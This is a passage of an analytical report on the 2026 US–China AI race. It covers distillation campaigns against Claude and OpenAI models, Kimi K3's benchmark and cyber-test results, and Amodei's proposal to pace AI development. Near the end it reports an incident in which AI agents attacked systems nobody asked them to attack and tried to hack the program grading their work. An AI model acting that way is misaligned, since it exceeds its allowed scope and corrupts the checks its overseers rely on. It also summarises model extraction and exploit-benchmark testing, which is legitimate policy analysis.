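Each month of lag also matters more when progress is faster. Epoch found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points at the old pace and means about 8 at the new one, so the gap in capability could more than double even if China stayed exactly seven months behind.

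The length of the programming tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a model eight months behind the leader can complete tasks only a quarter as long. If the best American model could do work that takes a person 24 hours, a Chinese model eight months behind could do work that takes about six. Sacks's claim that "every month counts" is therefore more plausible when progress is fast, though it still depends on what the leading country can do with the extra capability.

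For some purposes the distance to the frontier hardly matters. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But it adds that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task. A customer who needs only that task has little reason to pay for a better model.

The same is true of attackers. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Two weeks earlier, Epoch had put the model six to seven months behind the frontier.

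## The accusation that Chinese labs copy American models

The estimates that put Chinese models four to eight months behind measure what the models can do, not how Chinese labs built them. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused those labs of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. If Chinese labs depend on American models for much of their progress, they could stay close to the frontier for years without being able to pass it.

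### What a model can learn from another's outputs

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They give the teacher many problems, keep its good answers and train the student to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

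A student model learns more from answers that include the reasoning, because it can imitate each step and not just the result. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning from customers. A teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts, including essays and plans, which the program that scored R1's attempts during training could not grade.

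The student model doesn't get the teacher's weights, its training data or the engineering that produced it. Reuters concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation also can't replace pretraining, because even 15 billion tokens of the teacher's answers would be only about a thousandth as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. Those answers matter most when developers later refine a model, which may take only thousands of examples, as the Shanghai project illustrates.

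Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing models on their models' outputs, but Reuters reports that distillation itself is not illegal.

Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. American companies also trained their models on other people's work without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

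### The companies' accusations

Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* traces the accusation to January 2025, when David Sacks made it publicly. OpenAI began raising it privately soon after DeepSeek's R1 came out. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News reported that OpenAI's evidence included accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

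Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave far more detail. The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than three-quarters of the exchanges, Moonshot for about a fifth, and DeepSeek, the company Washington worried about most, for less than 1%.

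Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions. It had matched technical details of the requests to specific DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It had also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

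The numbers were much larger in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September:

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Average per day, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
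| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given | – |

These counts are a poor measure of how much each lab learned. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs, which is closer to getting engineering help than to copying a model.

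Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. If so, anyone who tested Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models through those companies' services may sometimes have been measuring Claude. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek's V4 Pro by running the model on its own rather than using DeepSeek's service.

OpenAI described a smaller case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company had logged 16,000 attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked a core group of the accounts responsible to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, so most of them can't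 have contributed to that model.

### What the US government did

On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would create a public list of organisations that extract American models' capabilities and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memo and promised to work with American companies against it, PBS News (2026) reported. But Kratsios also wrote that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

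On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation so far, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it.

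The agencies listed the models and skills each company had targeted but did not say how they knew, and some of the details are hard to reconcile. They wrote that DeepSeek had used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of the 12 came out after R1 did in January 2025, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out that September, after the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for updated versions, so the agencies may have meant the updates. The list also leaves out o1, the model that R1 matched. The list is therefore very weak evidence that DeepSeek achieved the result that alarmed Washington by copying.

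The agencies also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, although DeepSeek had never presented the figure as the full cost.

They also wrote that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a "significant" amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became publicly available in June and K3 came out in July, so Moonshot could have used this data only late in training. Anthropic, which could see the requests, said Moonshot's went overwhelmingly to its older Opus models.

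### How Beijing and the companies replied

Moonshot declined to comment on the agencies' accusations. In July it had told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the agencies published them, and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of using security agencies to serve private companies and threatened countermeasures. *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, in the state newspaper Global Times, includes the ministry's claim that American companies have also extensively distilled Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry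 spokeswoman attributed China's AI to "self-reliance", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

Much of this defends distillation as a technique, which the American agencies and Anthropic also call legitimate. The charge of double standards is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. The ministry replied that such geographic restrictions are unfair.

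Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. When Commerce Department officials raised the alleged copying in Chengdu in July, their counterparts said they were open to acting on real theft of intellectual property but made no commitments, a US official told Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their outputs begins, which suggests that at least some of them are collecting outputs.

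### Whether a follower can pass the leader

A lab that learns from a rival's outputs has to wait for the rival to release a model, then collect answers, train and test, so it always trails in the skills it acquires this way. If the leader keeps its best model private, the follower cannot learn from it this way. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on their own method could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

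Chinese labs have stayed several months behind American labs since early 2025. We would expect a lag like this if they were copying, but original research done with much less computing power could also produce one, so the lag doesn't show whether they copy American models.

A student model can also outperform its teacher. It can learn coding from one model and mathematics from another, then improve by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may be an example. According to Anthropic, Z.ai built hacking challenges before releasing the model and collected another American company's solutions to them. GLM-5.3 later beat two leading American models at finding known software flaws, but not at exploiting real ones.

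How much copying matters depends on what "peer" means. A model that can find flaws in a power company's software is just as dangerous if its developer copied the skill, so American planners still have to prepare for it and may want to negotiate over it. Copying matters much more for forecasts. If it explains most of why Chinese models are close to American ones, blocking it should widen the gap within a few releases.

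A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, makes the fullest case that American policy could turn China from a close follower into a distant one. Its premise is that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. On this account, they stay close because of their talent and two workarounds: distillation, and getting restricted American chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad.

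The company described two possible worlds in 2028:

| | Washington acts | Washington does not act |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chips | Smuggling and foreign renting become difficult | Chinese labs keep getting American chips |
| World market | American AI is the backbone of the global economy | Cheap Chinese models and data centres win a fast-growing share |
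| Security | Defenders fix flaws before China has similar models | China's cyber forces have AI nearly as good as America's |

To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wanted the government to close gaps in chip controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. It also wanted Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests current law is unclear.

Anthropic cited its own model, Mythos Preview, as an example of why the extra months would matter. With early access to it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. With a long lead, defenders could do this before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic also argued that a close race would push companies to skip safety work, and that Washington would have more influence over Beijing on AI safety if the US were far ahead. But American labs also compete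 with each other, so a long lead over China would not remove the pressure to hurry.

Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the gap of 12 to 24 months. The low end would nearly restore the 14-month gap that followed GPT-4, when Chinese companies were new to building such models, and the high end would go well beyond it. The new policies would have to add four to 16 months to a lag of eight. Anthropic did not estimate how much distillation has narrowed the gap, so it is impossible to tell how many of those months would come from blocking it.

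Its argument about chips has more support. It cited an analysis predicting that Huawei's chips would supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It argued that better methods don't make up for this, because labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to those methods, and that the advantage compounds as AI does more of the research. If that's right, Chinese labs would fall further behind each year without the workarounds, and a 12-month US lead could grow to 24 months without further help from Washington.

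Anthropic also believes that copying makes the chip controls look weaker than they are. In its view, people see a strong Chinese model and conclude that the controls failed, when part of the model's ability came from American models. This is plausible, but a lab that can make up for missing chips by copying has still gotten around the controls. Anthropic answers that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips.

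### Original work and commercial interests

Distillation can't account for everything Chinese labs have done. DeepSeek could not have learned V3's engineering savings or R1's training method from a chatbot's answers. An early version of R1 also became much better at mathematics without any worked examples of reasoning. It was built on V3, whose training text probably included some answers from other models that people had posted on the web, but the improvement in mathematics came from practice.

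More recent claims of originality are harder to judge. Moonshot credits its architecture for Kimi K3, and Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models, but both companies have an interest in appearing original. Even if their claims are true, a lab can design an efficient model and still train it on Claude's answers. Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs innovate but thinks their innovations are not enough to overcome the shortage of chips.

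Anthropic and OpenAI have a lot to gain from restrictions on Chinese models. Many companies choose these models because they are cheaper, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, and dozens of start-ups wrote to the administration in July to warn against banning them. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when they made their accusations in the autumn, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* pointed out. Investors would pay more for either company if Washington kept the cheapest competitors out of the market.

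Outsiders can't check the companies' logs, and officials may have relied on them too. The best independent support comes from a person familiar with the Chinese lab Moonshot. According to The Business Times, that person told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because getting data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder. This makes large-scale distillation very likely, but doesn't show how much it has contributed to Chinese models.

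### Evidence that would separate copying from independent progress

The most direct test is what happens when a lab loses access to American models. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, one person told Reuters. If so, GLM-5.5 must have depended on American outputs to some extent. But the rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same month, so later delays could come from either cause.

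Chan's distinction in VOA offers a way to tell the two explanations apart, since blocking distillation should mainly slow updates to existing models, while a chip shortage should mainly delay new flagships. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an update, in November while GLM-5.5 was delayed, which looks more like a chip shortage. But one update is weak evidence, and Z.ai may have collected the data for it before the safeguards improved.

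Chan considers models trained entirely on Chinese chips "the real benchmark going forward". Such models would show whether China can do without Nvidia, but a lab using Huawei's processors could still train on answers from American models such as Claude.

A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one with outputs from American models and one without, and compare the results. Anthropic said in September that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected, but it gave no figures. Publishing those figures would let others estimate how many months of progress the Chinese labs gained from the data.

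Another useful test would be whether Chinese labs can match models they have never had access to. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview, which it never released to the public. If a Chinese lab equalled it in 2027, copying would be a less likely explanation, although the lab could have learned from Fable 5, the related public model. If a Chinese model gained a valuable capability before any American model had it, that would be stronger evidence against copying, because there would have been no American model to copy it from.

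## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the second alarm, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, an American news site had declared that the US had lost its lead in AI, the president's science adviser had accused Moonshot of copying Claude, and officials were discussing whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Nusca (2026), in *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?*, called it "the shock of DeepSeek R1 all over again".

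### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Like DeepSeek's V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, and it routes each token to 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot AI claimed in *Kimi K3* (2026) that changes to the design and training had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. At first, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own service. The company promised to release the weights by 27 July and published them that day, as Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

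Moonshot claimed less for K3 than some of the model's admirers did. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users would notice the difference.

K3 was also expensive for a Chinese model. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, up from $4 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) worked out what each model cost per task on its index, and added more rivals in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026):

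| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5 and half as much as Opus 4.8, but only 10% less than Sol, which scored higher. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, scored three points lower than K3 at a third of the price. People who described K3 as a cheap Chinese alternative were mostly comparing it with Anthropic's models.

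### From third place to ninth

K3 entered Artificial Analysis's index in third place and took first on Arena's front-end coding board, where people vote between web pages and other interfaces built by anonymous models. It was the first Chinese model to lead that board.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the boldest claim of parity, that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The claim rested on Arena's votes on front-end work, which is a narrow part of programming, and those votes are a poor guide to how models handle difficult problems. Two American models were still ahead of Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

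K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, behind Fable 5 and ahead of Sol. This result is harder to dismiss because AA-Briefcase is a private test of long office tasks, the kind of test on which Chinese models usually look weaker.

By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth on the index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The fall looks bigger than it was because one company can hold several places. If those four companies made all eight models ahead of K3, Moonshot still ranked fifth among developers.

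The fall does show how much K3's first ranking depended on its release date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues more generally in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that Chinese labs look a day further behind every day until they release something, and then seem to catch up all at once.

### The British and American cyber tests

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, had results within a week, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

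Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed the first, ExploitBench, to measure how far a model gets in turning known flaws into attacks. The model is given 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the early stages are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Later the model has to read and change memory that should be off limits, then take control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

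The second was "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used on earlier open models. K3 had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens for each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
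| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was therefore the best open-weight model on these tests, but far below the best American models. Ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed at most once in about a quarter of ten-attempt runs. But a model with a true rate of 60% would do that badly in fewer than one run in 500, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck.

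UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards for the tests. That is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but it may understate how useful K3 is to an attacker. Someone using Fable 5 or Sol would normally run into those safeguards, while K3's own did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but the simulated network had no active defenders.

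### What hacking scores say about general ability

K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench, which casts doubt on the claim that it had erased their lead. But two hacking tests cannot show how far behind K3 was in general. The testers did not publish an estimate of how many months it lagged. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models. They called the assessment preliminary.

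Chinese models also tend to do unusually badly at hacking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, was far behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hacking challenges but close to it in science.

Distillation may explain K3's weakness at offensive hacking. The Decoder points out that if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, it would have collected few examples of hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. K3 could then match American models at ordinary programming but not at attacks. The Decoder treats the test results as support for the distillation accusation, but they are weak evidence, because a lab that copied nothing and did not train its model to hack would have got similar scores.

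Mowshowitz was less willing to separate hacking from coding, because finding ways to break software draws on much the same knowledge as writing it. He cited a private cybersecurity test in which K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5, one tier below Sol. The simulated network attack also requires a model to keep to a plan over many steps, which matters in other long tasks. K3's result of 17 steps is therefore some evidence of a weakness beyond hacking, though its result on AA-Briefcase is evidence against one.

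Britain's involvement makes the findings easier to trust than if they came from CAISI alone, because Lutnick had already used CAISI's work to advertise American AI. CAISI's new leader had lasted four days in April. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had no permanent head and had recently stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

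### Sacks and Lutnick

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called K3's results "concerning" the day after the release. He blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

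A week later Sacks wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that Trump's light regulation was working, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). By then CAISI had published its results and officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Sacks had first cited K3 as a sign that America might lose, but now he cited America's lead as a sign that it was winning. The two positions can be reconciled, because he was first warning about new rules and then praising the existing approach. Still, he favored the same policy both times, so his argument depended little on the size of the gap.

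K3 did not show that regulation had slowed American companies, since OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released frontier models in the eight days up to its launch. Sacks had a better example. K3 fixed 15 serious security bugs that American models had refused to work on, according to Observatorio Global's *US-Chinese AI model*. Safeguards do harm when they block people trying to defend their systems, but the companies design those safeguards and could make them more precise without any change in the law.

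Howard Lutnick read the cyber tests as proof that the United States still led. In September he called the relationship between American and Chinese models "teacher-student", in Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), and said that America would stay ahead by continuing to define the frontier. The tests support his claim of an American lead, at least in hacking, but they don't show where K3 got its abilities. Despite his confidence, Lutnick was one of the officials who debated restricting Chinese models.

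In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted CAISI's findings but rejected Sacks's conclusion. He agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation was the reason. He thought the United States should consider working with China on AI for the common good instead of starting a new cold war.

### Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks"

Two days after the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), he wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

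An estimate like this can come from Artificial Analysis's figures, but it is fragile. Before Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Opus 4.8 led the index with 56 points. K3 scored 57, so by a strict count it had caught up with the frontier of 37 days earlier. But Artificial Analysis described K3 as comparable to both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and counting from GPT-5.5's release in April gives a lag of about three months. A difference of a point or so on one index therefore separates "weeks" from "months", and Epoch's index put K3 further back still.

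Fedasiuk thought export controls still slowed China's expansion by limiting how much computing power its companies could use to serve customers. For example, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within two days of the launch because its servers were near capacity. Fedasiuk said in The Nightly's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026) that if Chinese models kept improving, the race would be about "deploying frontier capability not building it."

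This policy is better supported than the estimate behind it, because a company with a slightly worse model and plenty of chips can serve more people than one with an excellent model and too few chips, whether the gap is five weeks or five months. Fedasiuk was also less certain than his title suggests. A few days later, he told Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that he didn't think anybody "truly knows what's going on".

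### Dean Ball and the economics of open models

Dean Ball had advised Trump's White House on AI before joining OpenAI as head of strategic futures. He considered K3 a capable model that distillation alone could not explain, although it "seemed very token hungry", according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. He was more interested in how open-weight models affect competing companies.

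Ball called such models "inherently decelerationist". Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, explains the reasoning. A strong free model forces closed labs to lower their prices, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect lower future profits and invest less, so the frontier advances more slowly. Lambert accepted this argument but welcomed the slowdown, because cheap models spread AI through the economy faster and give people more time to deal with new capabilities.

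Ball also predicted that the government would create enough legal uncertainty around Chinese models to deter large American companies from using them. Sacks took this as a proposal and replied, "Weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable," as quoted in it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball a "supreme idiot".

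Mowshowitz defended Ball, arguing that predicting a policy is different from asking for it. Ball also opposed an outright ban. But OpenAI would still have gained from the uncertainty, so Ball's critics had reason to be suspicious.

### Mowshowitz's four to six months

Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, and his median guess was six. His best evidence was a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. By that measure, K3 was a very good model that arrived when the trend predicted.

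He also thought K3's test scores somewhat overstated its ability. Moonshot had run every test at the model's maximum effort, which uses more tokens than many customers would pay for. K3 was also much larger than earlier Kimi models, and he doubted Moonshot could soon repeat such a jump in size. He published while few people had been able to use K3 properly, and said his estimate was less certain than usual.

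Lambert, looking at much the same evidence, put the gap at three to five months, down from the six to nine months that people had been debating. His range overlaps with Mowshowitz's, and neither thought a ban made sense. Lambert wanted the government to build up its ability to test models quickly, while Mowshowitz was willing to consider keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure. Mowshowitz gave a 10% chance that people would come to regret K3's release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a serious mistake, a worry that doesn't depend on whether K3 ranks third or ninth.

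### What had changed since R1

Investors were calmer this time. Nvidia's shares fell a little over 2% on the day, according to Mowshowitz, compared with about 17% after R1. Moonshot's announcement gave no training cost, so nobody could compare a figure like DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions American companies spend. By 2026 investors had also seen that American companies did not cut their spending on chips when several strong Chinese models came out. Mowshowitz counted ten possible repeats of the "DeepSeek moment" between R1 and K3.

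US officials responded to K3 faster and with more specific accusations than they had to DeepSeek's R1. CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek's models eight months after R1's release, but its assessment of K3 took seven days. Michael Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 and had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export rules restrict. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's account (Stan, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security opened an investigation into Chinese companies' use of such chips.

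The arguments had changed much less. People again concluded from one impressive ranking that the American lead was over. Sacks again presented a Chinese model as a reason for lighter regulation, as he had when he said R1 proved Trump right to scrap Biden's rules. The Trump administration's response had changed, though. In January 2025 Trump had welcomed DeepSeek's cheaper method as good for American companies, but now his Treasury secretary was threatening sanctions.

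### Whether any policy followed

Most of the restrictions under discussion were old proposals. Axios, as quoted by Interconnects, reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its trade blacklist, and the White House had considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared that the restrictions would harm innovation had blocked them. Some of those officials had since left the government, and K3 gave supporters of the restrictions another chance.

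Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, debated the options with Lutnick and Scott Bessent over several weeks. The options included sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times report described in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them, and 179 start-ups signed a letter warning that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence".

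The opponents won, at least for a time. The administration turned to making American models more competitive, and people in the industry expected nothing drastic before Xi Jinping's visit in September. The opponents had money at stake, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

The US government acted against Chinese labs later in the year. Its security agencies accused them of distillation in September, and a rule on rented chips followed in November. K3 may have hastened both measures, but officials had been working on distillation since the spring and on chips for years. Neither measure stopped Americans from using K3.

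A source familiar with the government's discussions described to Axios a "slower and more durable" approach of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models, according to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. Ball had predicted something similar. A bank or hospital deciding whether to build on K3 would have to consider that Washington might later penalise it for using the model, even though doing so was legal.

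## The proposal to slow AI development and the objection that China will not, September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. The essay came out on 12 September 2026, two months after Kimi K3. Amodei anticipated the objection that China would not slow down too, so he limited the slowdown to the size of the democracies' lead. Until then, people had mostly used the gap with China to argue about chips and regulation. Under Amodei's rule, the gap also determined how much time American companies could spend on safety.

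### What Amodei proposed

Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act on their own and researchers would have learned little by studying them.

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had been drastically faster since about that summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers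 across the internet.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
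2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. To protect the American lead in the meantime, he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on renting chips abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

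### How much time a lead would buy

Qian quotes Amodei's central claim that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, especially the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than this lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Suppose that Chinese labs keep their present speed and American labs slow to a fraction *v* of theirs. The gap then closes by 1 − *v* months every month, and Chinese labs draw level after:

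lead ÷ (1 − *v*) months

If American labs lead by eight months, as CAISI estimates, they could stop completely for eight months or work at half speed for 16 before Chinese labs caught up. The table also shows leads of three months, near the low end of recent estimates, and 18 months, the middle of the range that Anthropic hoped tougher American policy would produce by 2028.

| American lead | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed | Total delay gained |
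|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months | 18 months |

Spreading the delay over a longer period doesn't add to it. Only the 18-month lead would provide the extra year or more that Amodei wanted. Most estimates for 2026 put the lead at four to eight months, so by his own rule the democracies could not gain enough time by themselves. Using the whole lead would also leave them level with China. To stay three months ahead, they could delay by five months if their lead were eight months, or by 15 if it were 18.

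The rule works only if someone can tell how fast the frontier is moving. Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". The conflicting estimates of the gap support his argument. An error of a few months could wipe out a three-month lead but would matter much less to a country with an 18-month lead.

### If Chinese labs depend on American models

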